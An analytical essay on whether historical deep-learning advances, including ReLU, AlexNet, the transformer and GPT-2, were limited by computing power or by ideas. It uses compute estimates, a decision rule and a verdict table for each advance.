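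Barnett counts only the experiments that researchers reported. He leaves out unpublished failures, the earlier work behind each method and most of the later work confirming that the method held up at scale. If 200 ideas had each needed as many experiments as the transformer paper reports, running them all would have taken BlueGene/L 3.6 years. But researchers with less computing would probably have run smaller experiments and stopped the unpromising ones sooner. Barnett finds that the computing used per method grew 2.5-fold a year, while the computing available per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips explain only part of the increase.

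### Where each case is weakest

All three studies started from methods that had succeeded. Gundlach and colleagues and Sanderson and colleagues tested changes that researchers already considered important, and Barnett took his list from two leading models. None of them counted the ideas that looked just as good at small scale and then failed.

Suppose one in 200 candidate ideas works, and a small test passes 90% of good ideas and 10% of bad ones. Out of 200 candidates, about 21 would pass on average, each with only a 4% chance of being the right one. Researchers would then have to test all 21 at a larger scale. If each test took a tenth of the compute of GPT-2's final run, the 21 tests together would occupy BlueGene/L for nearly a year. Someone today who reruns only the winning idea at small scale sees it pass and doesn't have to test the other 20.

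The claim that a breakthrough had to wait for enough computing power is open to a different objection, because people could say this whenever the breakthrough happened. If GPT-2 had appeared in 2014, they could have said that graphics cards had only just become good enough, and in 2024 they could have said the same of the H100. To be testable, the claim has to name a threshold and explain why less computing power would not have been enough. For example, an experiment could refute the claim that a transformer with a hundredfold handicap cannot beat an LSTM below 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

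Gwern's Catch-22 explains how researchers could get stuck but gives no such threshold. In *2019 News*, Gwern named scaling as the theme of the year in AI and gave GPT-2 as one example. A claim made that year that history could not have gone otherwise needs as much scrutiny as a claim that the method was always obvious. The experiments with LSTMs don't settle the question either, because Gwern's argument is mainly about neural networks competing with hand-built systems.

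McCarthy's claim has the same flaw, since "if only we knew how to program them" could apply to almost any computer. For the methods people now know, the claim is wrong. The Cray-1, a leading supercomputer of the late 1970s, had a peak speed of 160 million FLOP per second. GPT-2's final run would have taken about 200,000 years on it, and even Karpathy's 2026 recipe would have taken 8,500 years. An entirely different program might have worked on such a machine, but nobody has written one, so the mere possibility is poor evidence of what people could have done in 1981.

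### The decision rule

One can decide between the two by asking whether more computing power or more and better thinking at the earlier date would have brought the advance forward by more years.

The added computing and the added researcher time should cost about the same. Otherwise, anyone can get the answer they want by making one much larger than the other, for example by comparing a million times more computing with one extra graduate student. On the earlier assumptions, $10 million in 2005 would have paid for roughly 165 days of BlueGene/L or 67 years of a researcher's work.

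More thinking means more researchers, more time or better analysis, but not the finished design, because that would assume the search had already succeeded. We must also assume that researchers would have spent any extra computing on the methods they believed in at the time. In 2005, that might have meant larger tables of word counts, in which case a faster machine would have done little for neural networks. But if a few people would have used the machine to train larger networks, their results could have changed other people's minds, as MIT FutureTech argues.

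| More computing alone | More thinking alone | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Much earlier | Little change | Compute-limited |
| Little change | Much earlier | Idea-limited |
| Much earlier | Much earlier | Either would have helped; compare the years gained |
| Little change | Little change | Both were needed, or something else was missing |

"Both", in the last row, is a real answer, not a failure to decide. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how research can stall when its inputs are complements, meaning that each is worth little without enough of the other. The paper is about how far AI can speed up its own development, but the reasoning also applies to the past. Ten times as many experiments achieve little without a good idea to test, and the same is true of ten times as many ideas that nobody can test. Before choosing "both",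 one should check that the missing input wasn't something else, such as suitable text or a customer.

Small-scale evidence helps fill in the table. Shifting the images in the 1989 digit recogniser needed only a few more days on the same workstation, so more thinking would have been enough. For the Chinchilla rule, larger experiments would have helped most, though better analysis might have found part of the error. For the transformer in 2005, the answer depends on how much of its computing a first attempt would have wasted. If it was 90%, the main obstacle was thinking of the design, but if it was 99%, researchers also needed months on the world's fastest computer to find out that the design was any good.

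## Four advances judged by these steps

The decision rule can only be applied to a specific advance and date. The claims judged here are that researchers could have had ReLU and better starting values in 2000 instead of around 2010, AlexNet in 2007 instead of 2012, the transformer in 2012 instead of 2017, and GPT-2 in 2005 instead of 2019.

### ReLU and better starting values

Each unit in a neural network adds up its inputs and applies a function to the total. Before 2010, this was usually the sigmoid, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, or tanh, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. Both curves go flat when the total is far from zero. Backpropagation multiplies the correction by the curve's slope at each layer, so units on the flat parts pass back almost none of it and earlier layers barely learn. ReLU has a slope of 1 for every positive input.

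Badly chosen starting values cause similar trouble. Glorot and Bengio (2010), in *Understanding the difficulty of training deep feedforward neural networks*, worked out what happens to the correction signal as it travels back through layers of n units each. At the start of training, each layer multiplies the signal's variance by n times the variance of the starting values. The usual method drew those values evenly from between −1/√n and 1/√n, a range with a variance of 1/(3n). Each layer therefore cut the signal's variance to a third, and five layers cut it by a factor of 3⁵ = 243. Glorot and Bengio chose a range that keeps the variance roughly constant:

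±√6 ÷ √(units in one layer + units in the next).

For layers of equal width, this comes to ±√3/√n, so the whole improvement consists of making the starting values about 1.7 times larger.

They tested it on networks with up to five hidden layers, the layers between input and output. The table shows the share of test images the networks got wrong, for artificial pictures of simple shapes and for the MNIST digits.

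| Function and starting values | Shapes | MNIST |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sigmoid, usual values | 82.61% | 2.21% |
| Tanh, usual values | 27.15% | 1.76% |
| Tanh, new values | 15.60% | 1.64% |

The shapes task had nine possible answers, so guessing would be wrong about 89% of the time, and the sigmoid network had hardly learned anything.

ReLU brought a further gain. *Deep Sparse Rectifier Neural Networks* (Glorot, Bordes and Bengio, 2011) compared it with tanh in networks of two or three hidden layers. On NORB, a set of pictures of toys against cluttered backgrounds, the error was 16.40% with ReLU and 19.29% with tanh. On MNIST, it was 1.43% with ReLU and 1.57% with tanh, a difference of 14 images in 10,000, which chance could easily produce.

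A computer from 2000 could have run the smaller experiments. The 2011 MNIST networks had about 2.8 million parameters, so 100 passes over the 50,000 training images take 8.4 × 10¹³ FLOP. If a PC of the time sustained 100 million FLOP per second, training would have taken about ten days. The shapes experiment used 50 million images and would have taken nearly six months on the same PC, though the sigmoid network's failure to learn would have shown up much sooner.

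Rectification was also an old idea. Schmidhuber (2021), in *2011: DanNet triggers deep CNN revolution*, credits Kunihiko Fukushima with introducing ReLU in 1969. But Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville write in their textbook chapter *Deep Feedforward Networks* that Fukushima's networks of 1975 and 1980 applied rectification to other non-linear functions and did not use ReLU itself. Either way, researchers had rectification decades before 2010 and gave it up. The textbook suggests that sigmoids took over in the 1980s because they work better in very small networks. It says researchers avoided ReLU in the early 2000s because of a "somewhat superstitious belief" that activation functions must have no corners, and ReLU has one at zero.

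Citations are a poor guide to when a technique was invented. *Deep Learning using Rectified Linear Units (ReLU)* (Agarap, 2018) studied ReLU only in a network's final layer, but so many later papers credited Agarap with inventing it that he revised the paper in 2026 to correct the record.

The best-documented detour was pre-training, in which each layer first learns to model unlabelled data before the network learns its task. In an undated talk, *Deep Learning for Images, Soundwaves, and Character Strings*, Hinton blamed the decline of deep networks on a shortage of labels and the difficulty of adjusting the weights, and proposed pre-training as a solution to both. According to the textbook, it was widely believed from about 2006 to 2012 that ordinary deep networks would not perform well without such help. Glorot and colleagues found that pre-training reduced the error of tanh networks on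 NORB from 19.29% to 17.66% but made no real difference to ReLU networks (16.40% without it and 16.46% with it).

Researchers did not publish some of the evidence against pre-training at the time. In November 2011, researchers in Yann LeCun's group wrote *What is the Best Feature Learning Procedure in Hierarchical Recognition Architectures?*, but they did not post it until 2016. It cites then-recent results suggesting that pre-training adds little once a network has the right functions. Glorot and colleagues tried two other functions, got worse results and left the numbers out. Pre-training still helps when labels are scarce, so it was not simply a mistake.

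Geoffrey Hinton later described what had gone wrong. In *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*, slides from January 2015, he wrote that "we all drew the wrong conclusions" about why backpropagation failed in 1986, and gave four real reasons:

1. The labelled datasets were thousands of times too small.
2. The computers were millions of times too slow.
3. Researchers set the starting values in "a stupid way".
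4. They used the wrong non-linear function.

The first two items on Hinton's list are shortages, and the last two are ideas. An earlier version, in his online course *Neural Networks for Machine Learning*, says datasets were hundreds of times too small and computers thousands of times too slow, and doesn't mention the activation function. The later version raises the first factor tenfold and the second a thousandfold, so neither can be a measurement. Hinton was also explaining why neural networks disappointed people in 1986, which is a broader question than whether ReLU could have come earlier. A better function would not have made up for a computer millions of times too slow, but showing that deep networks learn better with ReLU takes far less computing than making them useful.

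A small test could still have missed the benefit. ReLU alone made no substantial difference to Karpathy's rebuilt digit recogniser, and the gain on MNIST was no larger than chance could explain. A researcher would have needed a deeper network or a harder task to see the benefit, but anyone could have generated pictures of shapes for such a task in 2000. Jarrett, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2009) found that rectification combined with contrast normalisation was the most important ingredient for recognising objects, and their results were among the first to change people's minds. Nair and Hinton (2010), in *Rectified Linear Units Improve Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, then found that rectified units learned better features than the on-off units they replaced. Zeiler, Ranzato and colleagues (2013), in *On Rectified Linear Units For Speech Processing*, found that rectified units also helped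 with speech.

One objection is that more computing power could have done the same job as ReLU. Schmidhuber's group trained deep networks in 2010 using plain backpropagation, without pre-training, and broke records with them. Agarap's 2026 comparison, with ten trials per function, also found that tanh networks trained reliably and only the sigmoid failed in deep image networks. ReLU was therefore one of several solutions. That weakens the case that it was indispensable, but it was free, so people who couldn't afford more computing power could still use it.

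Few people were likely to look for ReLU, because most of the field had moved on to other methods by the late 1990s. Even so, we can be highly confident that this advance was idea-limited. That verdict would change if notebooks or code from around 2000 showed that researchers had tested ReLU fairly and dropped it because the networks they could train were too small to benefit.

### AlexNet

AlexNet is a convolutional network, which applies the same small feature detector at every position in an image and so needs far fewer parameters than a fully connected network. Schmidhuber dates the basic design to Fukushima's work in 1979 and its first combination with backpropagation to 1987. A document-reading network that LeCun described in 1998 had seven layers and 60,000 parameters, while AlexNet had eight layers and 60 million parameters. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost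 everyone by surprise* describes few other differences in architecture. Dropout was a recent addition, though Schmidhuber regards it as a variant of a rule from 1990.

Computers available in 2007 could have handled the final training run. The two GTX 580 cards each had a peak speed of about 1.6 trillion FLOP per second, so five to six days of training at 30% utilisation comes to roughly 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. BlueGene/L could have done that in under two hours. Two of Nvidia's best gaming cards from late 2006, each with a peak speed of about 350 billion FLOP per second, would have needed about 25 days at the same utilisation. Each had only a quarter of the GTX 580's memory, so the programmers would probably have had to spread the network over more cards.

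People had also tried graphics processors for this purpose before. Schmidhuber lists a 2004 program that trained ordinary neural networks 20 times faster on a graphics card, and a 2006 one that sped up shallow convolutional networks fourfold. Programming the cards became easier after Nvidia announced CUDA, its system for running general programs on them, in 2006. In 2011, Dan Cireșan and colleagues in Schmidhuber's laboratory sped up a deep convolutional network, now called DanNet, 60-fold.

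DanNet won four contests before AlexNet won any, in Chinese handwriting, traffic signs, image segmentation and the detection of dividing cells in tissue. In the traffic sign contest it misread 0.56% of images, compared with 1.16% for people. Schmidhuber concludes that ReLU and dropout helped but weren't required, and that the only important job at the time was to make known training methods much faster. He has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the contest results are public and show that deep networks on graphics cards were winning before AlexNet.

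None of those contests required a network to tell apart a thousand kinds of object. The missing input for that task was labelled pictures. Fei-Fei Li began collecting them for ImageNet at Princeton in 2007, and a mentor told her she had taken the idea "way too far". She and her student Jia Deng calculated that undergraduates would need more than 18 years to select and label the images. Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for hiring people to do small online tasks, cut this to two years. The finished collection had 14 million images, and three people looked at each one.

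AlexNet was trained on the subset that Li prepared for her annual contest. It had 1.4 million images in 1,000 categories, a tenth of the full collection. If labelling time is proportional to the number of images, students could have labelled the subset in about two years without Mechanical Turk. So a dataset large enough for AlexNet was probably possible before 2007, though expensive, provided the web already had enough pictures.

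Small tests gave conflicting results, depending on how many labelled examples they used. In *Deep Learning*, LeCun (2008) showed that convolutional networks beat support vector machines, then the favoured method, when examples were plentiful. On MNIST, the networks had an error rate of 0.62%, compared with 1.40% for support vector machines. In *Learning Invariant Feature Hierarchies*, LeCun (2009) wrote "OUCH!" above the results for Caltech-101, a popular benchmark with only 30 training images per category. Learning hardly seemed to matter there. According to Jarrett and colleagues, a network with random feature detectors got almost 63% of the images right, and one that had learned its detectors got a little over 65%.

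A researcher who took Caltech-101 as the standard had good reason to think convolutional networks unpromising. The specialists knew better, but they mostly tried to train networks with fewer labels, and LeCun (2010) described new methods for doing so. In *How to learn an object recognition system with millions of parameters*, a talk that seems to date from the same period, Hinton reported networks with about 100 million parameters, trained in a few days on graphics processors with far fewer than a million labelled examples. These networks had more parameters than AlexNet, so a large network and fast hardware were not enough to produce the breakthrough.

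Li published ImageNet in 2009, and AlexNet won its contest only three years later, after support vector machines had won in 2010 and 2011. AlexNet's error rate was 16.4%, according to Hinton's slides, while the next-best team's was 26.1%. (An image counts as an error if the right answer isn't among the program's five best guesses.) A neural network could realistically have won in 2011, because Schmidhuber's group had a fast enough program by February of that year and Hinton had been telling researchers to buy Nvidia cards since 2009.

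We know little about the attempts that failed, but one small test from AlexNet's development survives, and Fleuret's lecture slides *Rectifiers* reproduce it. On small colour images, a network with ReLU reached a given training error six times faster than one with tanh. At that rate, a run that took a week with ReLU would have taken more than a month with tanh.

In 2007, the main obstacle to AlexNet was a lack of labelled data (moderate confidence). More computing power alone would have changed little, and so would more thought about network design. Rerunning AlexNet on the labelled pictures available in 2007 is the test most likely to change this judgement. If it beat the methods of that time by a margin similar to its lead in 2012, the advance was limited by ideas instead.

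### The transformer

The claim about the transformer is that a good laboratory could have produced it in 2012 on hardware like AlexNet's. The 2017 paper, *Attention Is All You Need*, reports training the standard model in 12 hours on a machine with eight chips. That machine's peak speed was about 27 times that of AlexNet's two cards, so the cards would have needed roughly two weeks at the same utilisation. The larger model, which took three and a half days in 2017, would have needed about three months on the two cards. A company with a few dozen cards could comfortably have trained both.

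The transformer, introduced in 2017, uses several techniques that nobody had in 2012. The Adam optimiser appeared in 2014, residual connections in 2015 and layer normalisation in 2016. Schmidhuber notes that working networks had at most a few tens of layers until 2015, when his group's Highway Networks, followed by residual networks, passed a hundred.

Researchers in 2012 also lacked a reason to think of attention. That reason came from a translation system that Sutskever, Vinyals and Le built in 2014, which Hinton describes in his slides. One recurrent network read a sentence and compressed it into a single list of numbers, and a second network wrote the translation from that list. The system took less than one person-year to develop and beat the best earlier results on its data. But a single list loses detail from a long sentence, and that same year Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio let the second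 network draw on every word of the original. They had added this mechanism, called attention, to a recurrent network, and three years later the transformer kept attention but dropped the recurrent part.

Schmidhuber claims a much older ancestor. He points out that a transformer with a simplified form of attention is mathematically equivalent to a fast weight programmer, a design from his work of the early 1990s in which one network rewrites another's weights as it reads. The equivalence is easy to check. Suppose the words so far have keys k₁, k₂, … and values v₁, v₂, …. If one leaves out the step that turns relevance scores into percentages, attention's output for a query q is

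v₁(k₁·q) + v₂(k₂·q) + … = Wq, where W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + ….

Each new word adds one term to W, so W behaves like a set of weights that the network keeps changing. But W stays the same size however long the text is, so new words interfere with what it stores about old ones. The 2017 transformer keeps every key and value separately, and the omitted step lets it draw mainly on one or two of them. The early work shows that someone could think of a closely related design in 1991, but not that anyone could have recognised its value or got from there to the transformer.

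Recollections from the team suggest that the transformer's value was hard to see even in 2017. Jakob Uszkoreit, one of the paper's eight authors, told Steven Levy for a 2024 history in *Wired* that an early version did about as well as the best LSTM systems but no better. The project improved after Noam Shazeer joined and wrote his own version of the program. If the early version used about as much computing as the published standard model, the curves that Gundlach and colleagues measured imply that it wasted about 95% of that computing, a twentyfold handicap. This estimate is rough because the curves come from a different task and from less-tuned LSTMs. But the same curves imply that a team with that handicap could have detected the transformer's advantage on a 2012 machine, given some weeks of training.

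The paper partly records the search in a table of 18 variations on the standard model, with different layer sizes, numbers of attention heads, dropout rates and ways of encoding word order. At 12 hours each, training them took about nine days on one machine in 2017, and would have taken about eight months on AlexNet's cards. Most of the changes made a modest difference. Using a single attention head instead of eight, for example, lowered the score by about one point on the usual 100-point scale for translations. The table covers changes to a design that already worked, so it doesn't show how many designs the team discarded before that.

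Google's translation researchers were the most likely to try, because they had the computers, the data and a product that needed faster training. Similar teams existed in 2012, but they were working on other kinds of translation system because the recurrent translation models that led to the attention mechanism did not exist yet.

This suggests, with only low to moderate confidence, that the transformer was idea-limited. The missing ideas came in a burst after AlexNet, when cheap graphics cards and new money had drawn many more people into the field. If cheaper computing caused that burst, the transformer was indirectly compute-limited. Evidence that researchers had built attention-only networks before 2014 and abandoned them as too slow to train would show that it was compute-limited.

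### GPT-2

GPT-2's final run would have cost about $10 million on BlueGene/L, and a project that included a search would have cost roughly $40–100 million. Whether anyone in 2005 would have spent that much depends on what else they had to work with and what they expected to get.

Finding enough text was not the main difficulty. Google's 2007 paper *Large Language Models in Machine Translation* counted word sequences in up to 2 trillion tokens of text, about 200 times the 10 billion tokens in GPT-2's training set. Somebody would still have had to select the good text.

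The Google paper is also the best reason to think that someone might have expected scale to work. Translations kept improving as the tables of word counts grew, so an investor in 2005 who believed in scale could have funded larger tables. That would have been the wrong investment, because word counts don't help with sequences that never occurred in the training text, and no amount of text contains every sentence of ten words or more.

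Neural networks offered no comparable encouragement. Glorot and Bengio write that researchers had apparently not succeeded in training deep multi-layer networks before 2006, and the largest version of GPT-2 has 48 layers. As late as 2015, Hinton's slides presented the value of scale as one engineer's hunch. He wrote that Jeff Dean of Google had decided a few years earlier that neural networks might do amazing things with enough computation, and that it was "beginning to look as if he was right". Hinton was a leading advocate of neural networks and was still this cautious three years after AlexNet, so a funding committee in 2005 had very little evidence that scale would help.

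OpenAI was in a far better position in 2019 because it had already seen a smaller version of GPT-2 work. In June 2018 it had released the first GPT, a transformer with 117 million parameters that was trained on books and then did well on a range of language tests. GPT-2 followed eight months later, with a similar design, up to 13 times as many parameters and more training text.

A team in 2005 could have tried a large LSTM without inventing a new architecture. The LSTM would have needed about 600 times as much computing as the transformer to reach GPT-2's level, or some 270 years on BlueGene/L, according to the curves of Gundlach and colleagues. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the measurements, and a less capable model might still have impressed people. But even if the estimate is a hundred times too high, the final training run alone would have taken nearly three years.

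People who think ideas were the obstacle sometimes propose a thought experiment that makes an unfair comparison. Researchers in 2008 given the recipe for a small GPT model might have built it within a year with the graphics cards of the time, while researchers given today's computers but no recipe might have needed many years to get as far. Both guesses are plausible, but the recipe includes the results of other people's experiments as well as their ideas.

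The verdict for 2005, held with moderate confidence, is that both ideas and computing power were missing. It would change to idea-limited if a model trained using only methods published by 2005, within BlueGene/L's computing budget, wrote coherent paragraphs. The answer is different for a later date. The transformer appeared twelve years into the fourteen between 2005 and GPT-2, and the remaining two-year delay leaves little to explain.

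### The verdicts side by side

The table gives two verdicts on each advance. The first is based only on what the final run required and whether the data existed, and the second also counts the search that led to that run.

| Claim | Final run only | With the search | Confidence | What would change the verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU and starting values in 2000 | Idea-limited | Idea-limited | High | Records of fair trials around 2000 that showed no benefit |
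| AlexNet in 2007 | Limited by labelled data | Limited by labelled data | Moderate | A similar lead from the labelled pictures of 2007 |
| The transformer in 2012 | Idea-limited | Idea-limited | Low to moderate | Attention-only networks abandoned before 2014 as too slow |
| GPT-2 in 2005 | Idea-limited | Both ideas and computing | Moderate | Coherent text from 2005 methods on a 2005 budget |

Including the search for the recipe changes the verdict only for GPT-2. With the finished recipe, the project would have taken 165 days on BlueGene/L, and the obstacle seems to have been that nobody knew what to run on it. With the search included, it would have taken between 2.0 and 4.7 years, so a laboratory with the right hunch in 2005 would still have needed much cheaper computing to act on it. For ReLU, even a hundred failed experiments of ten days each would have taken ten PCs little more than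 three months.
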